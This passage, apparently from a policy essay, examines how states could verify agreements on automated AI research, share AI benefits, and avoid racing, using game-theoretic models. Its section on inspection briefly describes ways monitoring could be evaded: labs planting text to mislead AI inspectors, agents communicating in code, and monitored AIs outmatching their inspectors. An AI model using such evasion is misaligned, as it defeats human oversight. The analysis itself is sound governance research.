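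None of these experiments tested whether inspectors could detect automated research. They look for training or count operations, but AIs doing research spend much of their time on inference, as customer-service agents do. If an operator declares that it is running inference and then uses it to design a successor AI, Kimpson's monitor might flag nothing. To catch this, inspectors would need some way to examine what the AIs read and write.

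### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

No company or army will let a rival read everything its AIs produce. Cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, are a partial solution. An operator can hand over the hashes immediately and keep the data private unless an inspector asks to check a piece of it. If the operator has changed that piece since, its hash will no longer match.

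*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps would hash all the traffic. An auditor could later choose any part of it and have the operator send the original data to a secure facility, which would check that it complies with the rules. A separate gateway would remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the technical labels attached to the data. The design relies on passive splitters in optical cables and avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust.

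Random checks could be effective even if auditors read few records. If 1% of the records came from forbidden research, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But the auditor might not recognise it, because the operator could describe an experiment on training methods as routine software maintenance, or have its agents communicate in a code. Taps would also miss an idea that an employee memorised and took elsewhere.

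Auditors can check a declared training run by repeating a randomly chosen part of the computation and comparing the results. This shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so Baker and colleagues combine it with sensors that estimate the total work. The auditors would also need small computer clusters that both sides could physically secure.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, which could read code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying. The operator could erase an AI inspector after each visit, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. The researchers call the method speculative, and it would need extensive testing. The inspected laboratory might plant text to mislead the AI inspector, and a state accused of cheating could fairly ask for more evidence than a one-word verdict.

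Inspection would be harder if the monitored AIs were more capable than their inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it may be very difficult to build verification methods that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. Recursive improvement would make this problem worse with each generation, so inspectors would need better tools for every new model, and developers would have to wait for those tools before moving to the next generation.

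### People who know

Whistleblowers, intelligence services and interviews with staff can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as the real purpose of a project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but cannot say how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 500 people know, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39%. With 50 people, it is 5%.

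Automated research could therefore weaken this method by reducing the number of people in a secret project. The remaining staff would probably also be the people the state trusted most. A hidden site would still need builders, electricians and people to replace broken chips, although many of them may not know its purpose.

Intelligence services can fail to uncover the full extent of a secret programme. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the programme's extent only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Intelligence is also hard to share, because a state that reveals how it found a hidden site may lose the source, and other states may suspect that it invented the evidence.

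### What a hidden project could achieve

If a state holds 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for them to within 1%, then as many as 100,000 may be missing. Elon Musk's company xAI had that many in its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, which was then among the largest in the world. Developers have since built much bigger clusters, but at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, the missing chips would still complete a training run at the draft agreement's ceiling in less than three hours.

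An error of 1% is also optimistic. If the error were 5%, as the public count suggests, 500,000 chips might be missing. If the 5.9% limit on hidden computing applied at every declared site, the state could secretly do the work of 590,000 chips without hiding any chips. A better register would therefore be of limited use without better monitoring of the chips it lists.

The number of missing chips matters less if someone finds them quickly. With a 30% chance of discovery each year, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. To estimate the hidden project's progress in that time, suppose that automated researchers running on a million chips could make progress ten times as fast as today, and that the project runs copies of the same AIs on 100,000 chips. If progress is proportional to the number of chips, the project moves at today's pace. If the AIs duplicate much of one another's work,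 so that progress grows only with the square root of the number of chips, it moves about 3.2 times as fast as today. Supervisors meanwhile hold the legal recursion to half of today's pace.

| Time since the hidden project began | Chance of discovery by then | Hidden progress, proportional to chips | Hidden progress, with the square root of chips | Legal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 1 year | 3.2 years | 0.5 years |
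| 2 years | 51% | 2 years | 6.3 years | 1 year |
| 3 years | 66% | 3 years | 9.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 83% | 5 years | 16 years | 2.5 years |

There is therefore a 34% chance that the hidden project is still secret after three years, with at least twice as much progress as the legal one. These figures depend heavily on the assumed tenfold speed-up. If full automation only doubled the pace, the hidden project would make between 0.6 and 1.9 years of progress in that time, and might well fall behind the legal one. When progress is proportional to chips, a project with a tenth of the chips can keep up only if the possible speed is at least ten times the permitted speed. The same detection system could thus be adequate early in a recursion and inadequate later.

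The yearly chance of discovery would probably change over time. Construction leaves the most evidence, so a site that goes undetected in its first year may be much less likely to be found in its third. But the state would also have to hide the results, and using a sudden lead in AI without arousing suspicion would be difficult.

### Whether the methods are good enough for a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues object that states could not verify a moratorium. Baker and colleagues give this objection some support, because they expect that operators could get around security features in chips and external monitoring devices until those technologies improve substantially. Koopmanschap and Barten add that hidden sites become harder to find as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous work.

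Supporters of a treaty reply that no single method has to be perfect. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of exposing a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 47%. At 30% each, it would be 88%. However, the layers are largely but not fully independent. A state that built its hidden site inside a military base and staffed it with vetted officers would weaken several of them at once.

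Scher and colleagues believe their ban would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access and move to monitoring inside chips as the technology matured. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have the chips switched off. It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than that it is doing only permitted work. This is a strong answer to the claim that no treaty could be verified, but it is more useful for a ban than for a slow recursion, which requires the chips to keep running.

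In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missile launchers and relied mainly on satellites to check compliance. They did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count. The agreement worked partly because the negotiators chose limits they could verify, and because a few hidden missiles would hardly have mattered among thousands. A hidden AI project might matter far more, especially if the permitted recursive self-improvement were going much more slowly than it could.

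Supervisors of a recursion could also choose limits that inspectors can check with the available methods. For example, they could confine automated research to a few declared sites with a fixed number of chips, permanent inspectors and taps on every cable. Inspectors could then measure permitted research by counting chips, without having to separate it from commercial work in the same building. They would still have to look for automated research at commercial sites, but any they found there would be a clear violation.

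### How long the missing tools would take

Inspections of known sites and whistleblower programmes could probably begin within months of an agreement, since neither needs new technology. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months, but making it reliable enough for rival states and installing it around the world would surely take years. The power sensors need trials with many chips, real customers and opponents who know how the detector works. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes in which companies volunteer their data centres and specialists try to cheat.

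New security features in chips would take longest. If designing and testing them took two years, and the world's stock of chips continued to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, chips without the features would make up about 9% of the stock two years after sales began, or roughly four years after design began. Inspectors would still have to monitor or destroy millions of old chips. A treaty that restricted chip production would also slow the shift to the new chips.

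Meanwhile, the number of chips a hidden project needs would fall each year, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay also gives the hardware more time to spread and the supply chain more time to become harder to control. States that waited for complete tools before reaching an agreement might therefore find that those tools were no longer enough. They could reduce this risk by starting the chip register and the pilot programmes now, before agreeing on whether to permit a recursion.

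## What benefits would be shared, and whether the promise would hold

Inspectors can assure a state that its rival is going slowly, but a state that trails in AI would also want a share of the benefits before giving up its chance of winning the race. It would need to know what benefits it would receive, and whether the leading state would still share them once it had superintelligence.

### What there is to share

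*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the benefits by where they arise. States or companies can share the inputs to AI, such as compute, data, skilled staff and knowledge of training methods. They can also give access to finished systems or pass on some of the money those systems earn. Because a state can grow richer and still lose its independence, rival powers would also care about security guarantees and votes.

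| Benefit | Example | Can the giver take it back? | Does it help the recipient build rival AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | A yearly payment from AI profits | Yes, by not paying | Only through what the money buys |
| Access | Use of a model over the internet | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat, if the model can assist research |
| Compute | Chips on the recipient's soil | Only by force or a built-in switch | Yes |
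| Technology | Model weights or training methods | No | Yes, greatly |
| Security guarantees | A pledge not to use AI against the recipient | Yes, by breaking it | No |
| Votes | A say in when the next generation starts | Yes, by ignoring the result | No |

The benefits that are safest to offer a rival, such as access to AI models, are mostly also the easiest to withdraw. According to Dennis and colleagues, people in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria could not officially use leading models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in January 2025. A promise of access is worth little to a state that expects to quarrel with the supplier. Model weights would be a much more reliable benefit because nobody can recall them after handing over a copy, but the recipient could use them to start racing again.

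### Promises made before the gains exist

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through markets from those that someone shares deliberately. Timing also matters. States can negotiate sharing before the gains exist, while each still has something to offer, or rely on the winner to be generous afterwards.

Bostrom gives an optimistic argument for relying on generosity. If superintelligence opened up the resources of space, someone who owned a thousand galaxies could provide everyone alive with ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of those galaxies. But he doubts that anyone would find this prospect realistic enough to be calmed by it in the years before superintelligence, and he notes that charitable people and states may behave differently after such a profound change.

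The best-known proposal for committing AI companies to share their gains in advance is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. A company might agree early because the promise costs almost nothing while such profits are unlikely, but it might regret the promise if they arrive.

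OpenAI made a similar promise and then changed it. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the excess going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the parent about a quarter of the shares instead. The parent may well end up with more money this way, but the public that the cap was meant to benefit had no vote on the change, and neither would a foreign government relying on such a pledge. The windfall clause binds only companies, so it would not stop a state from taxing the profits away or nationalising the company.

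Bostrom's plan for wide foreign shareholding would let investors buy a claim on the benefits in advance. In his example, anyone in the world can buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Other classes carry 10 or 1,000 votes, and he suggests limiting these to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Each country might be limited to 20% of the company. He argues that this would spread ownership more widely than a national project, which would leave 96% of the world's people with no stake even if every American had an equal one. That is true, but mostly because the national project sets such a low standard. He concedes that shares would not be enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though they might pursue them less urgently.

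Dennis and colleagues discuss a more direct exchange, in which states receive benefits only while they meet safety standards. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Such conditions require benefits that the giver can withdraw, and a recipient that distrusts the giver values those benefits least.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

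The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this bargain into law. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

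Nuclear weapons have spread less than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and three of those (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The benefits promised in return for restraint have been more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fund for technical help, such as cancer treatment and pest control, is around €100 million a year for roughly 150 countries. About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, though most paid for them commercially. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but the five recognised nuclear powers still own nearly all of them and have set no date for giving them up.

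It is therefore doubtful that states gave up nuclear weapons because they were offered civilian technology. Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. The shared technology sometimes helped states build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although later work by Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power have rarely gone on to build a bomb.

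After India's nuclear test, the supplier countries tightened their rules, especially for uranium enrichment plants, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Many poorer states regard this as a breach of the bargain. The closest equivalent for AI would be to offer access to a model without sharing its weights, and recipients might make the same complaint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a similar treaty for AI and raises the question of how to give states an incentive to take part.

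### A bargain between two states

A small example shows when two rivals could both gain from an agreement. State A leads state B. If they race, A gets superintelligence with probability 0.6, B gets it with probability 0.2, and people lose control of it with probability 0.2. Superintelligence is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If loss of control also counts as zero for both, the expected value of racing is 60 for A and 20 for B, or 80 together.

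A supervised path with a 2% risk of losing control is worth 98. That is 18 more than the race, so both states can gain. If they split the extra 18 equally, each gains 9, leaving A with 69 and B with 29.

If the supervised path takes ten years longer, and governments value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait, the 98 shrinks to 98 / 1.03^10, or about 73. This is less than the 80 that the two states expect from racing, so no division can satisfy both. The longest delay both could accept is just under seven years. Ten years is a realistic delay to test because AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a path on which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

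But counting catastrophe as zero treats losing control of superintelligence as no worse than coming second. If each state counts it as −100 instead, racing is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 20 − 20 = 0 to B. The delayed deal carries little risk, so its total value falls by only about 3, to about 70. That is more than the combined 40 from racing, so the states could again divide it in a way that leaves both better off.

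| | State A | State B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, catastrophe counts as 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Supervised path without delay | 69 | 29 | 98 |
| Supervised path after ten years | No acceptable split | No acceptable split | 73 |
| Race, catastrophe counts as −100 for each | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Supervised path after ten years, catastrophe counts as −100 for each | 55 | 15 | 70 |

The probabilities are the same throughout, so two governments could agree on the risks and still disagree about whether to negotiate. But a government wouldn't need to fear catastrophe very much to find the ten-year delay acceptable, because giving catastrophe a value of −19 would be enough.

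The example also suggests that states bargaining in this way would not insist on a risk as low as Compton's three in a million. If catastrophe counts as −100 for each state, removing the last 2% of risk adds 6 to the value of the undelayed deal, and just over two years of extra delay would cancel that gain. States would need another reason to insist on a very low risk, such as concern for future generations or for people in other countries.

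### What the example hides

The two states might disagree about their odds of winning. If A thinks it has a 0.7 chance, B thinks its own chance is 0.4, and both accept the 20% risk of catastrophe, then A expects 50 from racing and B expects 20. Together they would demand 70, the whole value of the delayed deal. The states could easily be this overconfident, because AI is so hard for outsiders to measure.

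The example also postpones every benefit by ten years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan as slowing development while also spreading AI broadly. If a little over a quarter of the value came from weaker systems that arrived without delay, the slow path would be worth more than 80, even with catastrophe counted as zero. Including these earlier benefits seems the most important correction, because less advanced AI could do a great deal for medicine and industry in ten years.

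The loser of the race might end up much worse off than zero if the winner gained what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" and could impose its will on its rivals. If each state valued losing this way at −50, and catastrophe again at zero, racing would be worth 50 to A and −10 to B, and the delayed deal would be worth far more than the race. Fear of defeat can therefore favour a deal, but only if the deal prevents defeat, and the example just assumes that A will pay.

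### Why the winner might not pay

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides would lose less by agreeing in advance to its likely result. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise to treat its rival well, but later it will be able to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to the promise. The rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance.

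Superintelligence could shift power further and faster than anything Fearon had in mind. In the undelayed deal, B stops racing at the start and A owes B 29 at the end. A keeps 69 if it pays and 98 if it refuses. States normally pay what they owe because they want to be able to trade, borrow and find allies later. A state that could automate its economy and defeat any army might not need trade, loans or allies.

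B will foresee this. Racing is worth 20 to B, so it should accept the promise of 29 only if it thinks A is at least 69% likely to pay. When both states count catastrophe as −100, racing is worth nothing to B, and it should accept the delayed deal if the chance of payment is above about 9%. A state that greatly fears catastrophe can therefore accept a fairly unreliable promise, unless it thinks a broken promise would leave it worse off than losing the race.

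A might also break its promise for ordinary political reasons. The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that the *AI 2040* plan has the United States pay a "Citizen's Dividend" to deal with rising unemployment. A government facing millions of unemployed voters could find it hard to send the same money abroad.

A state that promises to share the benefits of AI could cheat without openly refusing to share them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, note that the United States and China could share models almost for free, since one country's use of a model doesn't prevent the other's. But either could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. The state receiving the benefits could also break its word by taking them and continuing to race, so both sides need more assurance than a promise.

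### Remedies

Joint custody of the weights would let B withhold something A needs. With Forethought's divided key, for example, partners could block the model's use but could not force anyone to pay. The key also fails if the host seizes the model while it is running. If the host's engineers remember how to train another model, the key protects B only for the months that a new training run takes.

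Spreading the compute is a more reliable remedy, because a state that already runs its share of the AIs doesn't have to wait for a payment. Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory that merges a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. Each country would get its own version of the model, and the two would split the compute for running it roughly equally. They argue that the model is of little use to a country that runs one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

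The split would have to cover future chips as well. If A's half grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, and B's half stayed the same, B's share would fall to 23% after one year and 8% after two. The arrangement also works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of all others, so each government would have to trust inspectors to find any secret competitor. Goldstein and Salib say less about the danger that two countries with equal shares of superintelligence would start a new race, using it to build more chips or weapons.

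Staged release splits one large promise into many small ones. A shares each generation of AI, or the income from it, before starting the next, and B resumes its own programme if A stops sharing. If ten generations were equally valuable, B would never be owed more than a tenth of the total. But if each generation were worth twice as much as the one before, the tenth would be worth more than the other nine together, and A could share those nine and withhold the last. Slow progress helps because A has less to gain from withholding a smaller advance. B would also have to keep enough chips and staff to make its threat to resume believable, which would make it easier for both states to return to racing.

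Ukraine's nuclear disarmament gives staged exchange some support. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send Russia at least 200 of the Soviet warheads on its territory within ten months, and Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations over the same period. The exchange went ahead, and the last warheads left in 1996. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain also pledged, with no end date, to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that pledge in 2014, when Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold, although it had never had the codes to launch them.

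A could instead pay in advance, but only from what it already owns. If the prize of 100 were worth $100 trillion, B's 20% chance of winning would be worth $20 trillion, or roughly two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. B could also spend the money on chips. Paying in shares would ease the limit on A's funds, because share prices may already reflect the future profits and B could sell whenever it likes. Bostrom suggests legal barriers to expropriation, public pledges by governments, and data centres in several countries that could seize them if the United States broke its promise. But Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, which showed other states that their foreign property depends on good relations.

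Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might enable countries to make binding commitments. States could perhaps build a system that carried out the agreed division even if its host government ordered otherwise. They would first have to find a way to make an advanced AI reliably follow instructions, and then convince each other that nobody had tampered with it. But the promise has to be credible years before then, when B decides whether to stop racing.

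Of these remedies, spread compute and staged release seem the most useful, because both leave B with something of its own if A defaults. They also increase B's power the most, so A may refuse them.

### Gains compared with a rival's

In the example, each state cares only about its own total. In practice, governments also compare their gains with their rivals', since wealth can pay for weapons. Suppose A counts each unit B gains as a loss of half a unit, and B does the same for A. The undelayed deal gives each state 9 more than racing, which each would now value at 4.5, so both would still want it. The deal would become worthless only if each state minded its rival's gain as much as it valued its own. The shared danger makes rivalry even less of an obstacle, because avoiding a catastrophe that would strike both states gives neither an advantage over the other.

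It is a stronger objection to particular forms of sharing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would be attracted by access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, and that these are the things Washington would be most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) supports his point about Washington, at least for the companies. The paper says it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, and describes access to chips as the most important ingredient. Anthropic has its own reasons to want that policy, but it is also one of the companies that would be asked to share.

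Sharing income would be less threatening than sharing technology, and sharing medical discoveries would be the least threatening. But these benefits may not satisfy a state that fears for its survival. Bostrom notes that many people and governments have "positional" preferences, meaning they care about their rank and no amount of wealth can satisfy them.

Sharing technology could also undermine the bargain. If A's help raised B's chance of winning a race from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered A's to 0.5, B could demand 10 more at the next negotiation. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which shared technology gives a trailing state a realistic chance of winning, so it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. They suggest combining sharing with checks on how the recipient develops AI.

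### States with no frontier AI to bargain with

Most states have no chance of winning the race, but they would suffer if it ended in catastrophe. In the example, a third state, C, might have a 0% chance of winning and value catastrophe at −100. The race would then be worth −20 to C, and the delayed deal about −1.5, even if C gets no share of the benefits. A and B therefore would not need to offer C anything for its consent.

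Some of these states are in the chip supply chain and, as Forethought points out, could threaten to withhold lithography machines or other equipment from the United States. Many more could offer land, electricity and freedom from inspectors to a hidden project, so the leading states have an interest in keeping them in the agreement. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) accordingly proposes that many countries take part in the moratorium and share the benefits, while few take part in the most advanced research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also covers a proposal to certify states that follow the rules and have them restrict trade in AI products with the others, which would both reward joining and penalize staying out.

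Under Forethought's proposal, countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a tenth of the project's shares. Half of that tenth would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every UN member outside the founding group qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, Fiji would get about $280 million, or $300 a person, and India about $10 billion, or $7 a person. India earns nearly $400 billion a year from exporting services, many of which are office and software work that AI can increasingly do. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could take away the advantage poorer countries now have in labour-intensive work, so payments of this size might not make up for the damage.

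A state like C also has the least protection if the payments stop, because it never entered the race and so can't threaten to resume it. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that had planned around shared benefits could end up more dependent than before. They recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve development goals. These benefits would be small compared with a share in superintelligence, but the country would keep its power lines, internet connections and trained engineers even if the leading states later broke their promises.

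## Whether rival states would choose slow progress

Two states can share the benefits of a slow path only if both of them slow down. Many people who think a race to superintelligence would be dangerous still expect one, for reasons that fit into five steps:

1. The first state to reach superintelligence gains a lasting advantage over the others.
2. Leaders believe this.
3. They judge the risk of racing tolerable.
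4. They cannot be sure that their rivals are holding back.
5. So they race.

The conclusion is less secure than it looks because the steps affect one another. For instance, the more powerful superintelligence is in the first step, the worse it would be to lose control of it in the third.

### A prize worth racing for

Katzke and Futerman argue that the first step requires superintelligence to bring a sudden jump in military power, since rivals could match gradual gains or intervene before they added up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think AI might do this by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing an impenetrable missile defence.

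They also report doubts. Fearon, who described the commitment problem, argues that states could thwart such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal the technology so quickly that any lead would be short. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP. If AI made states stronger by degrees, reaching a particular point first might not matter much.

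Nobody can settle this in advance, so leaders' beliefs matter more. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which suggests that some people near power take the prospect of AGI seriously. Rendall and colleagues think most policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, and they doubt that China's leaders are racing toward it. But disbelief wouldn't produce slow progress either, because a leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to fear losing control of it and may let companies go as fast as the market allows.

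### How the risk changes the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, model the third step. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The first country gets F and the second gets S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. When the rival holds back, racing pays if

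(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > c

Suppose F is 100, S is 20 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 20. If c is only 10, the payoffs are as follows, with state A's first in each pair.

| Cost of added risk: 10 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| A races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gains 10 or 20 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 50 each. They would each have had 60 if both had held back. If c is 30, the game changes.

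| Cost of added risk: 30 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A now does best to hold back if B does, but still does best to race if B races. Since mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, restraint depends more on each state's confidence that the other will hold back than on its willingness to sacrifice its own interests.

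The expected loss c is the added probability of catastrophe multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. If governments count losing control as a loss of 200, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma once they think racing adds more than ten percentage points of risk. If they count it as a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to two points. Because c depends on the added risk rather than the total risk, someone who puts the risk at 30% in a race and 29% on a slow path may be terrified of superintelligence and still see little reason to go slowly. The game is a stag hunt only if leaders believe that slow progress is much safer than racing, not merely that AI is dangerous.

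Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the first step should also expect a high c. A sudden jump in AI's abilities leaves the least time to test whether people can control it. It also gives a rival reason to go to war, unless the rival hasn't noticed, can be deceived, or thinks it can still win. If the rival hasn't noticed, there is no race to win, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. If the rival thinks it can win, the race must be close, and neither side has time to spare for safety. They also warn of concentrated power at home, and conclude that racing is self-defeating.

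The paper's payoffs make restraint very attractive. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (The paper's table swaps the last two values, which would contradict its explanation.) On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

A sceptic would object to the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which makes it far worse for a state than holding back together with its rival. Many advocates of racing believe the opposite. If states valued racing alone at 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works well against people who expect a sudden, decisive advantage and ignore its dangers, but less well against people who expect a large advantage to build up over several years, with time to fix faults along the way.

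*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. It cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, as well as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Biden's successor revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is much less clear among leaders than in polls.

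### If the rival is already racing

In both tables above, A gains 20 by racing when B races, and a larger c would not change that. Both states incur c as soon as one of them races, so A cannot avoid it by holding back when B races.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy a technology that is growing in value. Whoever deploys first takes almost everything, but a disaster would ruin both. Because the loss from a disaster is the same whether a player goes first or second, it cancels out when the player compares the two. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss once they count the risk. A worse catastrophe widens this region, because it makes deployment less worthwhile without giving either player a reason to wait. Tan expects smaller disasters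 to change nothing, since the winner would still take almost everything.

The cancellation depends on whom a disaster harms. In the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster harms only the developer who cut corners, so the risk deters that developer directly. Losing control of a superintelligence would probably harm others too.

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing, since Abraham and colleagues study states that have yet to choose and Tan studies a race that has already begun. If Tan is right, much depends on whether the United States and China are already racing. Rendall and colleagues, who argue without a formal model, think China is not yet racing to superintelligence and warn that American talk of a race could start one.

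Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. In their model, each of two states chooses to race or pause. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced, a figure they base loosely on expert surveys, and zero if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1, and C measures how bad losing control would be on the same scale. W measures the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. The last variable is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When this uncertainty is low, a small gain in speed nearly decides the race. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds.

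| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race if C is | Stag hunt if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty (0.1) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

So in the first row, if a state thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, it should pause even if its rival races. Tan says no catastrophe, however large, could make pausing the better choice when a rival races.

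The disagreement comes from what "pause" means. In the first row, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time, and its superintelligence is safe for everyone, so pausing lowers the risk to the world. If pausing meant a real halt, the state's chance of winning would be zero. Racing would then be better by 0.425 whatever the value of C, and Tan's cancellation would apply again.

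The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model therefore behaves more like slow and careful development. The model supports the path proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang more than it supports a ban, at least when the rival is already racing. But it assumes that the race ends when the first state succeeds. If the careless state could finish its own superintelligence a month later, the careful state's win would save nobody unless it could stop its rival.

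### Knowing what the rival is doing

In a stag hunt, the fourth step decides the outcome. With the RAND payoffs above, A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will do so is above 20/c. That threshold is 67% when c is 30 and 20% when c is 100. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that verification can be far from perfect and still suffice if racing is dangerous enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, because it could take advantage of B's restraint.

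Knowledge of a different kind can do harm. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

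The chance of disaster then depends on what the teams know about ability. These figures follow from the paper's formulas:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
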